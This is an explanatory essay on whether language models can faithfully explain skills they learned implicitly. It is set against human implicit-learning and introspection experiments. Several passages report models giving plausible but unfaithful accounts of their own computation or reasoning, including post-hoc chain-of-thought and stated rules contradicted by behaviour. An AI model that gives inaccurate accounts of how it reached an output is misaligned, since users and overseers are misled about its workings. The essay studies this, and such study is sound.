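# Whether language models can explain skills they learned implicitly

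## What it means for a model to explain a skill it learned from examples

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it acquires most of its abilities from examples. It learns the rules of English word order or of polite refusal from text in which people follow them, without anyone writing the rules down for it. This is called implicit learning, which means picking up a regularity that nobody has stated to the learner or trained it to state. People also learn this way. Psychologists study it with artificial grammars (made-up rules for strings of letters), and philosophers dispute whether such know-how is knowledge of facts. Whether a model can explain what it learned this way matters in practice, because a model will readily answer a user who asks why it did something, and its fluent answer may have nothing to do with what it learned.

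Suppose a developer takes a finished model and trains it further on several thousand choices between two lotteries, such as $40 for certain against a coin flip for $100 or nothing. In every example, the correct reply is the letter of the riskier option. No example contains the word "risk" or a reason for the choice. After training, the model picks the riskier option nearly every time, even on new lotteries. The developer then opens a new conversation and asks the model how it chooses. If it replies, "I like to take chances," the reply is correct. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether the model gave that reply because of what it had learned or would have given it anyway.

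In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Google model on risky economic decisions without ever training it to describe itself. They then asked it to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety.

### What the training scores

The usual training methods give no credit for a true answer to the developer's question. To see why, it helps to go through them.

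A model is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights, and training adjusts those weights. In pre-training, the stage that gives the model its broad knowledge, a program feeds the network a stretch of existing text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This reduces the error, defined as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. The error is near zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Through these adjustments, the network develops whatever internal patterns reduce the error, without a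 programmer putting them in.

The resulting model continues texts but is not very good at answering questions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a model at this stage completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continuing with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards, turns such a model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind used in the lottery training, applies the same next-token error to sample replies. Reinforcement learning scores whole replies that the model has produced and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer, or from a program, such as the unit test and exact-match check described in Verma's *What Broke & Why*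 (2026).

Pre-training compares the model's output with text people have written, supervised fine-tuning compares it with a sample reply, and reinforcement learning scores it by a rater's preference or a checked result. None of them checks what the model says about itself against how it behaves. In the lottery case, the error falls as the probability of the riskier letter rises, regardless of how the model would answer a question about its habits. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model explains itself in one context and acts in another, while training scores each output separately. In its example, a small Llama model stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but then complied when a user asked for an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers.

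Training may even reward inaccurate explanations, because raters who cannot see inside the network will tend to prefer the explanation that sounds best. Accurate self-explanation could still arise as a by-product, and developers can add a score for it, as some researchers have. But a model's skill at a task does not show that it can explain how it does the task, so this ability has to be demonstrated case by case.

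### Tendencies, inputs and computations

"How do you choose?" can also mean several things. The developer may want to know about a tendency, such as whether the model favors risk. The answer is then a self-description, and the developer can check it by counting the model's choices over a few hundred new lotteries. Or the developer may want to know which features of a particular lottery affected the model's choice. The answer is then a self-explanation, an account in words of why the model gave this output. To check it, the developer can run the model on a counterfactual, a version of the input with a cited feature changed, and see whether the choice changes. Or the developer may want to know about the computation, the steps inside the network that led from the text to the letter. Checking that answer requires examining the network's internals. One technique, activation patching, copies internal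 values from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on questions about both inputs and internals. They asked which kinds of text an internal feature responds to, how changing an internal value affects the output, and whether removing part of the input would change the answer. They needed a separate measuring procedure for each kind of question.

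A model can be right about one of these things and wrong about another. Suppose that in every training example the riskier option also contains the largest dollar figure, so a model could get them all right by picking that figure. For a model that did this, the explanation "I go for the riskier option" would describe its tendency correctly, at least on ordinary lotteries. The explanation "I compared the odds" would be wrong about the input, since the odds made no difference. The two rules would lead to different choices between a coin flip for $100 or nothing and a lottery with a 10% chance of $140 and otherwise $40. Both pay $50 on average, but a model that responds to spread would take the coin flip, which has the wider spread, while one that responds to the largest figure would take the other lottery.

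Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a real case in which a model gets the right answer but misdescribes how it computed it. Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks how it got there, the model instead describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such hints. This is a conjecture, but it fits the way training rewards the model's outputs, since the model could improve at adding or at explaining without improving at the other.

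### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if a listener finds it convincing, and faithful if it names what actually drove the behavior. Carrying the 1 is a plausible explanation but not a faithful one. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If the figure-picking model said "I took it because $100 was the biggest number on the page," the explanation would be faithful but would persuade nobody that the model had chosen well. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation. They also cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

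A listener can judge an explanation's plausibility just by hearing it, but testing its faithfulness takes an experiment, and Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual experiments are adequate. Most of these delete or mask part of the input and check whether the answer changes. But a model may change its answer because a comma is missing, answer the same prompt differently on different runs, or keep its answer because of background knowledge after the relevant words are gone. These are good reasons to repeat a test over many wordings and runs, but they do not seem to be reasons to abandon it. If an explanation names a feature and the model's choice stays the same over many trials without that feature, the explanation is doubtful, even if the model's answers are noisy.

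Within a conversation, a language model computes each new token partly from internal values it stored while processing earlier ones, so information about what caused a choice could reach a later explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that models lack access to the processes behind their outputs because explaining and predicting are the same process, but this does not rule out that possibility. Experiments are needed to determine whether any useful information reaches the explanation this way.

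### Three routes to a correct report

A model's report about its own behavior can be correct for different reasons. The model may have access to the state that drives the behavior, so that whatever makes the model favor the riskier lottery also influences its statement "I like to take chances". It may be relying on a general theory, because its training text contains many remarks about what people and chatbots do with money, and a guess based on them will sometimes be right. Or it may have read its own earlier outputs. If the conversation already contains ten risky choices, any reader could see the pattern.

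An outsider could supply everything that the last two routes give the developer. Philosophers call the special way a person knows her own mind privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. A person knows she is hungry without watching herself, while everyone else has to rely on her face, her words or a measurement. For models, it is easier to test a comparative definition, in which privileged access is a way of knowing about oneself that gives better answers than an outsider could reach with the same evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the outsider may use any method that takes no more computation than the model's own.

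*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition under which a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state and that state is a cause of the description. Song and colleagues reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, looks at the thermometer and announces a fever. The announcement is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

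Comşa and Shanahan had models write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Song and colleagues repeated this experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, and varied whether the sentence should be factual or crazy. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text, and no better than chance. They were inferring the setting from their own text, using a poor theory of what random text looks like.

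Experimenters can test how a model arrives at an explanation by ruling out other ways it could have done so. If the tendencies it learned are arbitrary, it can't work them out from general knowledge. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between options such as condos or loans according to randomly drawn weights, so a model was as likely to learn to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They also put the same questions to the original models, to measure how accurate answers based on common sense alone would be. They asked for the weights in a fresh conversation that showed no choices, so the model couldn't infer them from its earlier answers.

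Another test compares the model with an outsider. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model trained on the same data about the first model's behavior. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses a much simpler outsider, a classifier that sees only the input. In earlier experiments where models had appeared to report on their own hidden states, these classifiers did as well as the models or better, so success at those tasks does not show that the models have privileged access to their own states.

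A model's report about itself may not depend on the state it describes, even if it is more accurate than any outsider's. The lottery examples could have taught the model to choose risk and, separately, to call itself a risk-taker. The essay *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this problem causal bypassing. A model that had merely stored the sentence "I am risk-seeking" might keep producing it after later training had made its choices cautious. The most informative experiments therefore change the state and check whether the report changes too.

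In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether removing a hint would change its answer, then patched its internal values at one position after another. The patches that affected the answer were largely the ones that affected the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a comparison model whose explanations fitted its old behavior better than its current behavior. Some correlation is expected in any model, because both prompts contain the same exam question and a patch may alter how the network represents it. The difference between the two correlations is therefore better evidence than the 0.89 alone that the explanation depends on the process that produces the answer. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions,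 but is neither universal nor reliable.

Singh and colleagues would ask for more than dependence. They want evidence that the model represents its own states as states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity crosses a threshold, which would be reliable without monitoring anything in that richer sense. Dependence is enough for the question of whether a model can explain what it learned, because that question is about what the model can report. Consciousness is a separate subject, which the experimenters also set aside. Plunkett and colleagues use "introspection" to mean only informational access, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models have metacognitive awareness.

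### Reasoning written before the answer

In the lottery case the explanation came after the choice, so it could not have caused the choice. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can cause the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that writes out the steps of a long multiplication, for example, may be using those steps to reach its answer.

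A model may also have chosen its answer before it writes out any reasoning. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that helps compute the answer from reasoning that rationalizes an answer already reached. A rough test is to cut or alter some of the steps and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines the network's internal values instead. On some tasks, a simple classifier could predict the final answer from these values before the reasoning began, and pushing them along the classifier's direction affected the answer far more than equally large pushes at right angles to it. Reasoning is therefore not necessarily faithful just because it appears before the answer, though it may still affect the answer, since a model might lean one way at first and then correct itself.

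Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning fully explains how it reached its answer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose reward depended on a correct final answer and on putting the reasoning between the required tags, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such a reward favors text that helps the model reach the right answer, even if the text isn't a full account of how the model got there.

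A model's written reasoning can be part of the computation that produces its answer without explaining the skill it learned. The lottery model might write that it chooses option B because B could pay $100 and option A pays only $40. Deleting the remark about the $100 may well change the choice, so the choice probably depends partly on the text. But the text doesn't explain why a possible $100 should outweigh a certain $40, and that preference is what the model learned from thousands of examples.

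## Human experiments on learning rules without being able to state them

People also act on rules that they learned from examples and can't put into words. Most English speakers can hear that "a red big barn" is wrong but can't give the rule for ordering adjectives. Such cases are hard to study because nobody knows which sentences a speaker has heard. To avoid this problem, the psychologist Arthur Reber, who coined the term "implicit learning," invented a tiny language of letter strings in 1967 and taught it to adults in a lab. They learned to tell legal strings from illegal ones but could not state the rules. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether these people lacked conscious access to what they had learned or the experimenters had asked them about the wrong thing.

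### Reber's artificial grammar

Reber's artificial grammar was a finite-state grammar, which works like a board game. A token moves between a few squares, each move writes one letter, and the string is complete when the token leaves the board. The grammar below, which uses the letters M, R, T, V and X, is one Reber adopted after his 1967 grammar. Some of his critics also used it, including Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*.

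- At the start, write M and go to square A, or write V and go to square B.
- At A, write T and stay at A, or write V and go to C.
- At B, write X and go to either A or D.
- At C, stop, or write T and stop, or write R and go to B.
- At D, stop, or write R and stay at D, or write M and stop.

MTTV is legal because the M leads to A, each T stays there, and the V leads to C, where the string may stop. VXVT is also legal; it passes through B, A and C. MXVT is illegal because only T or V can follow an opening M.

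In Reber's 1967 experiment, some participants memorized strings generated by a grammar and others memorized random strings (described in Shanks and St. John, 1994, *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*). In this procedure, participants usually learn that the strings followed rules only after memorizing them, and then sort new strings into legal and illegal ones (Perruchet, 2008, *Implicit Learning*). Reber's participants sorted 79% of 44 new strings correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but could not report the rules.

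A result like this is called a dissociation, meaning that a person's performance shows knowledge that their reports do not, or the reverse. Reber concluded that people have an unconscious mechanism that extracts abstract rules from examples and stores them in a way that people cannot consciously report.

Later participants have often scored much lower than 79%, and a score of 60% may be only weak evidence of learning. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* (Reber and Perruchet, 2003) collected the scores of untrained control groups from 16 experiments and found that they ranged from 45% to 60%. Untrained people may find some test strings more regular-looking than others. An experimenter therefore needs an untrained group for comparison before concluding that the trained participants learned anything.

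### A hidden pattern in a reaction-time task

Pawel Lewicki and colleagues found a similar dissociation in 1987 without using letter strings. As Shanks and St. John describe the task, participants watched a screen divided into quarters and pressed a button to show which quarter contained the digit 6. In each set of seven trials, the digit appeared alone on the first six and in a display of 36 digits on the seventh. Its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7.

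Over 4,608 of these harder trials, participants became faster. Practice alone could explain that, so toward the end the experimenters changed the rules so that the target appeared in the diagonally opposite quarter. Responses slowed, which suggests that participants had been anticipating the old position. But none came close to stating a rule, and none could even say which four of the six easy trials mattered.

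### Learning fragments instead of rules

Both results are puzzling only if the participants had learned the experimenter's rules. They could not have reported those rules if they had instead learned something simpler that usually gives the same answers.

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, had 50 undergraduates study legal strings and judge new ones, with 15 more students as controls. To give a reason for each judgment, participants underlined the part that made the string legal or crossed out the part that made it illegal. Someone who crosses out the MX in MXVT has in effect reported a small rule, that X can't follow M. Dulany and colleagues collected each person's rules, many only partly correct, and used them to predict that person's judgments. The predictions left no significant residual, so no measurable accuracy was left for an unconscious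 grammar to explain.

The marks could still have been afterthoughts. A participant who rejected MXVT because it looked odd, and then had to mark something, might have picked the oddest-looking pair. Her marks would then fit her judgments without having influenced them. Reber and two colleagues criticized the method, and Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) replied in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment* that it relies on assessment at the moment, not on recall. This addresses forgetting but doesn't rule out afterthoughts.

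The marks are also ambiguous, as Perruchet and Pacteau point out. A participant who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never legal, that it is illegal in fourth place, or that it can't follow R. They therefore tested one specific proposal, that participants mostly learn which pairs of letters can occur.

In their first experiment, some students studied 20 legal strings for ten minutes, while others studied only the pairs of letters that made up those strings, such as XV and MT, in matching proportions. Nobody could work out the full grammar from a list of pairs. Students who had studied whole strings judged about 60% to 63% of the test strings correctly, against 57% for those who had studied pairs. But some of the test strings were illegal only because of their first letter, and nobody could have learned from the list of pairs which letters could come first. Without those strings,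 the scores were 59% for students who had studied whole strings and 61% for those who had studied pairs.

If people know only pairs, they should also accept illegal strings made entirely of legal pairs, such as VRRRM, which is illegal because R can't follow an opening V. In the second experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau compared strings of this kind with strings that contained an illegal pair. They scored each student by subtracting the percentage of legal strings wrongly rejected from the percentage of illegal strings rejected, so that random answers give a score of zero. Students averaged 19.6 on strings with an illegal pair and only 7.0 on strings with a legal pair in the wrong place. The 7.0 was still better than the score of controls who had studied scrambled strings, and it seemed to come mainly from knowing how strings begin. So the students knew a little more than a list of pairs, but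 far less than the grammar.

The third experiment tested whether people could report the pairs. Another 58 students studied the strings and then rated all 25 possible pairs on a six-point scale, from certain that a pair had not appeared to certain that it had. Pairs that had appeared averaged 4.4, and the others averaged 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then simulated a student who rejects any string containing a pair she doesn't recognize. The simulation scored 18.9 on the test from the first experiment, compared with 17.2 for the real students.

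This is a close match, though Perruchet and Pacteau had adjusted the cutoff for "recognized" so that the simulation would reject a realistic share of strings. They also used one group's ratings to predict another group's judgments. The experiment therefore shows that the kind of pair knowledge people can report would be enough to produce the usual scores, but not that any individual relied on it.

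Reber also cited an anagram experiment as evidence that people learn something more abstract, but other researchers later challenged this interpretation. In the experiment, which he ran with Lewis in 1977, participants rearranged letters into legal strings. The frequencies of letter pairs in their solutions correlated with those in the whole artificial language (0.72) but not with those in the strings they had studied (0.04), which suggested that they had learned the grammar itself. Perruchet and colleagues (1992), in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, repeated the experiment with people who had seen only a list of pairs. They found the same pattern, so it must have come from the procedure. One likely cause is that the letters in an anagram limit which pairs anyone can make.

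The transfer experiments are harder to dismiss. Reber and others found that people still beat chance when the test strings use entirely new letters, with M always becoming C, for example, and X always becoming P. Knowing that MT is a legal pair doesn't directly help with the new letters. But a participant could notice that MTTV and its translation both have a doubled letter in the middle, and so beat chance without knowing the grammar. Perruchet adds that people do worse with new letters than with the original ones. He describes a study of spelling patterns that schools don't teach, in which this gap did not shrink over five years of experience with print, as it should have if readers were gradually forming abstract rules.

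### The information and sensitivity criteria

Shanks and St. John turned the objections into two general requirements. One, the information criterion, is that a test of reportable knowledge must measure the knowledge participants actually use to perform the task. Questions about grammar rules don't meet this criterion if participants were using letter pairs.

The reaction-time experiment fails it too, because Lewicki and colleagues counted a report as correct only if it gave a full sequence of the four relevant positions and the position that followed. But trial 6 alone helped predict the next position. If the target was in quarter A on that trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in A or D as in B or C. A participant who had learned this pattern could respond faster, but her report would not have counted even if she had described the pattern perfectly.

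The sensitivity criterion requires a test of reportable knowledge to be as able to detect that knowledge as the performance test is. In the reaction-time task, the screen, the keyboard and the rhythm of the trials reminded participants of what came next. They had none of these cues when they had to describe the sequence. Other research shows that cues can matter a lot, since people recognize items that they fail to recall unprompted, while the reverse does not happen. Motivation also matters. Perruchet reports that participants in one sequence experiment scored at chance when they had to recognize parts of the sequence. When Shanks and Johnstone repeated the experiment in 1999 with a cash reward for each correct answer, recognition was very good.

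An experiment may find a gap between how well people perform and what they can report with one kind of question but not with another. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, tested people on isolated parts of strings and also asked them to describe the rules freely. Their judgments of the parts were accurate enough to account for how well they classified whole strings, but their descriptions of the rules were not.

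Shanks and St. John use a 1992 experiment by Lovibond to show that evidence of unconscious learning could meet these criteria. In the experiment, one of two pictures signaled an electric shock. Participants moved a pointer throughout to show how strongly they expected the shock, while Lovibond measured their skin's sweat response. Some participants never learned to expect the shock more after one picture than the other, and their skin responses to the two pictures didn't differ either. If the skin responses had differed, Lovibond would have had good evidence of unconscious learning.

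Twenty years later, Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four criteria. They kept sensitivity, renamed the information criterion "relevance," and added reliability and immediacy. A test is reliable if its results are unaffected by factors that don't affect the behavior, such as a wish to please the experimenter. An immediate test comes during the behavior or right after it, before people forget. But asking people about a pattern while they are still learning makes them look for it. In one study that Shanks and St. John discuss, participants were aware of 18% of the relationships between pictures when asked only at the end, and of 77% when also asked during learning.

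Newell and Shanks also distinguish the current basis for a decision from how the person acquired it. A diner who orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy can explain her choice correctly even if she has forgotten that her mother taught her this. By the same standard, a participant who can name the letter pairs she is using has explained her judgment, whether or not she remembers where she saw them.

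Statistical noise can also make it look as if people know more than they can report. Suppose a single memory produces both a person's reaction times and her recognition score, and each measurement contains some random error. A researcher who picks out the people with chance-level recognition will include some who do remember the sequence but whose scores were lowered by random error. These people will still respond faster, so the group will seem to have knowledge it can't report. Shanks and Perruchet built a single-memory model of this kind in 2002, and Perruchet says it reproduced the pattern in their data fairly well.

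None of these critics denies that people can learn to do things they can't fully describe. Shanks and St. John say that this happens and has interesting implications for applied psychology, but they deny that it shows the learning was unconscious. Whichever side is right about consciousness, we can conclude from these experiments that skilled people often can't explain their skill when asked in an ordinary way.

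### Confidence, bets and control

Defenders of implicit learning have tried to avoid the problem of what to ask by having people judge their own knowledge. Perruchet describes two such tests, which Dienes and colleagues proposed in 1995. Participants say how confident they are in each answer. They meet the guessing criterion if they do better than chance on the answers they call guesses. They meet the zero-correlation criterion if they are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

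Suppose a participant judges 100 strings and gets 65 right. She says that 40 of her answers were guesses, and 26 of those are right, when about 20 would be right by chance. If other participants show the same pattern, the group meets the guessing criterion. She was confident about her other 60 answers, and 39 of those are right. Her accuracy is 65% in both cases, so her confidence doesn't predict it, and she also meets the zero-correlation criterion.

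Another participant also gets 65 right, including 20 of his 40 guesses and 45 of his 60 confident answers. He meets neither criterion, because he is at chance when he says he is guessing and 75% correct when he says he is sure. A third participant gets 24 of her 40 guesses and 41 of her 60 confident answers right. If that pattern held over many more strings, she would meet the guessing criterion, because she beats chance when guessing, but not the zero-correlation criterion, because she is more accurate when confident.

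People differ in what they call a guess, and a cautious participant may use the word for anything short of certainty. The confidence scale also affects the results. In 1997, Dienes and Altmann found zero correlation between confidence and accuracy using a scale from 50 to 100, and Tunney and Shanks got the same result with that scale in 2003. But when Tunney and Shanks offered just two levels of confidence, participants were consistently more confident in their correct answers. The zero correlation may have meant only that people find it hard to put a number on a faint feeling of confidence.

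Wagering, which Persaud and colleagues used in 2007, replaces the confidence rating with a bet. For example, a participant might stake $1 or $2 on each judgment at even odds. If she is right 65% of the time, she gains an average of 30 cents per dollar staked, so if she knew how well she was doing, she should always stake $2. If she stakes $1 as often on her right answers as on her wrong ones, she seems not to know when she is right. Newell and Shanks count wagering among the more careful attempts to measure awareness. But a participant who hates losing money may stake $1 even when she knows she is probably right.

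Confidence ratings and bets measure whether a person knows that a string is legal, which Dienes and Scott later called judgment knowledge. They do not measure structural knowledge, which is knowing why the string is legal. An English speaker would bet heavily against "a red big barn" and still be unable to state the rule. This limitation matters more for explanation than for consciousness, since a participant can fail both of the 1995 criteria for unconscious knowledge, and thus count as aware, without being able to explain her judgments.

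Another approach is to test whether people can avoid using what they learned. In 2001 Destrebecqz and Cleeremans trained participants on a sequence of positions and then asked them to produce a sequence that avoided it. Some still produced parts of the trained sequence more often than the baseline would predict. Perruchet reports that Wilkinson and Shanks could not reproduce the effect in 2004.

Hayes and Broadbent (1988) offered perhaps the most ambitious evidence for two separate learning systems, looking for a factor that would affect the systems in opposite ways. In their task, as Shanks and St. John describe it, participants tried to make a simulated person friendly. Attitudes ran from 1 (very unfriendly) to 12 (loving), and the simulated person's attitude followed the formula *O* = *I* − 2 + *r*, where *I* was the participant's attitude and *r* was randomly −1, 0 or 1. Participants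 could explain what was going on in the version where *I* came from the current turn, but their explanations were very poor in the version where it came from the previous turn.

Hayes and Broadbent then changed the −2 to +2. The change set people back more in the delayed version. But when they also had to call out random letters or digits, which occupies conscious working memory, it set them back more in the version they could explain. That reversal is hard to explain with a single learning system, but Green and Shanks found no sign of it when they tried to replicate it in 1993.

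### Where the dispute stands

In 2008 Perruchet concluded that no known procedure reliably produced learning without any conscious knowledge of what had been learned, though he did not conclude that awareness is necessary. A person may recognize a letter pair only because it is easy to read, so a good recognition score doesn't prove conscious knowledge. He thought there was better evidence that people use what they have learned without intending to. Adults tend to draw a circle clockwise if they start near the bottom and counterclockwise if they start near the top. He and Vinter guided people's drawing to reverse this pattern, and the training changed how they drew freely long afterward. Even a participant who had noticed the reversal would have had no reason to adopt it.

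Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision making they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that many of the awareness tests were weak but thought Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence for such influences.

More recent work has not settled the disagreement. In *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?*, Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2019) gave people 480 strings to classify, with feedback after each one. For two finite-state grammars, with 15 participants each, accuracy rose well above chance, yet nobody could report any part of the rules, even after a multiple-choice questionnaire about them. Accuracy also changed markedly when the experimenters handed out a diagram of the grammar, so participants had probably not been using it before. They had clearly learned a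 skill without being able to state the rules. But the information criterion still applies because the questions were about the rules, and participants might have been able to describe the fragments they had been using.

In *The power of the cognitive unconscious*, Ziori (2023) defends implicit learning as a powerful process with many applications. But she acknowledges that findings in the field conflict, and she calls for better ways to separate conscious from unconscious processes.

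### Which of these tests can be run on a language model

Sher and Winkielman observe that the hypothesis of unconscious influence predicts the same data as the hypothesis that people's reports about their abilities can fail to match those abilities. Researchers can test the second hypothesis on a language model, without assuming that it is conscious, by measuring how well it performs, asking it what it has learned, and comparing its answer with its performance.

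The information criterion applies to the lottery model from the previous section. If that model has learned to pick the largest dollar figure, asking it "Do you compare the odds?" tests for knowledge it does not have. Before counting a model's explanation as wrong, a researcher has to find out what the model learned, for example by testing it on cases like VRRRM, where the simple rule and the intended rule give different answers.

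The sensitivity criterion also applies, but researchers can take it too far. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to label strings as legal or illegal and then asks whether MX is legal. This question is as sensitive as possible because it is nearly the same as the training task, so a correct answer may show only that the trained skill extends to two-letter strings. "Which letters can follow M?" is a better test of whether the model can explain its judgments, but the model could fail it just because the wording is unfamiliar. Researchers need both kinds of question, and a model that can answer only the first has shown little ability to explain its judgments.

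Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a researcher can save a trained model and put each question to a fresh copy. The model has no time to forget, and one question can't give it hints about the next, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between asking early and leaving the learner undisturbed. Researchers can also test control, as they do with people, by telling the model to avoid the pattern it has learned and counting how often the pattern appears anyway.

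The zero-correlation criterion requires only confidence ratings and a record of right and wrong answers, so researchers can apply it to a model. A strong correlation would show that the model's stated confidence helps predict whether its answers are right. A correlation of zero is harder to interpret, as it was with people, because a different confidence scale might reveal a correlation.

The guessing criterion depends more heavily on conscious experience. When a person says she is guessing, psychologists take her to be describing how answering felt, and her accuracy on those answers is interesting because it conflicts with that feeling. A model may say "I'm guessing" because its training rewarded modest language. Its accuracy on those answers can show that it underestimates its ability, but is evidence of unconscious knowledge only if the model also has conscious experience that the knowledge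 is missing from.

Wagering works on people because they want the money. Promising a model points in the prompt may change what it writes, but the model won't necessarily try to win them. If a developer trained a model with rewards that depended on its bets, the bets would show how well it had learned to predict its own accuracy, whether or not it was aware of what it knew.

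## Human experiments on the reasons people give for their own choices

People who have learned an artificial grammar often can say little about its rules, but when asked why they took a job or bought a coat, they usually give a reason right away. Other people can rarely check that reason. Psychologists have checked such reasons by setting up choices where the experimenter knows something about the cause that the person choosing may not.

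### Two experiments by Nisbett and Wilson

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby in a store which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

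Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments. They suggest that shoppers looked from left to right and waited to choose until they had seen the later pairs.

Since the stockings were identical, a shopper who praised the knit or sheerness of her pair was wrong about the stockings, but she may still have been right about why she chose it. The last pair's position may have made it seem sheerer when she handled it, and that impression may have decided her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that the experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, when the proper target of introspection is the decision process itself. But "it was sheerer" is still not a fully faithful explanation, because it leaves out the position.

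The shoppers may also have denied the effect because they didn't want to look silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. Embarrassment is less likely in their experiment on word associations. They had 81 male students memorize a list of word pairs and later asked them to name the first thing that came to mind in a category, such as detergents. Eight of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to prompt "Tide." On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%.

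Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. To check whether these students had really noticed the effect, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who reported an influence with the number the pairs had influenced. Suppose 20 of 100 students who memorized "ocean–moon" say "Tide," compared with 10 of 100 who didn't. The pair then influenced about ten students. If 24 students report an influence, the ratio is 240%, and at least 14 of them are probably wrong. The actual ratios for the eight words ranged from 0 to 244%, so even the students who reported an influence may have been guessing.

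But the students' own reasons may have been partly true. One in ten gave the expected answer without prompting, and "ocean–moon" may have worked best on students who already had Tide at home. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

### The comparison with outside observers

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind. They imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies hadn't been at this one.

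They find the same pattern in an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and that the swinging cord had not. A twirling weight looks more like the solution than a swinging cord does, so it seems a more plausible cause.

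If people rely on a shared theory of behavior, outsiders who hold the same theory should give the same explanations without having made the choice. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction by having women read a long application for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five factors: whether the candidate was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the candidate in four ways and then said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

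Nisbett and Bellows measured the actual effect of each factor by comparing the average ratings of participants who had read about it with those of participants who hadn't. They then calculated how strongly the participants' reports correlated with the observers' predictions, and with the actual effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.

| Rating of the candidate | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
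|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
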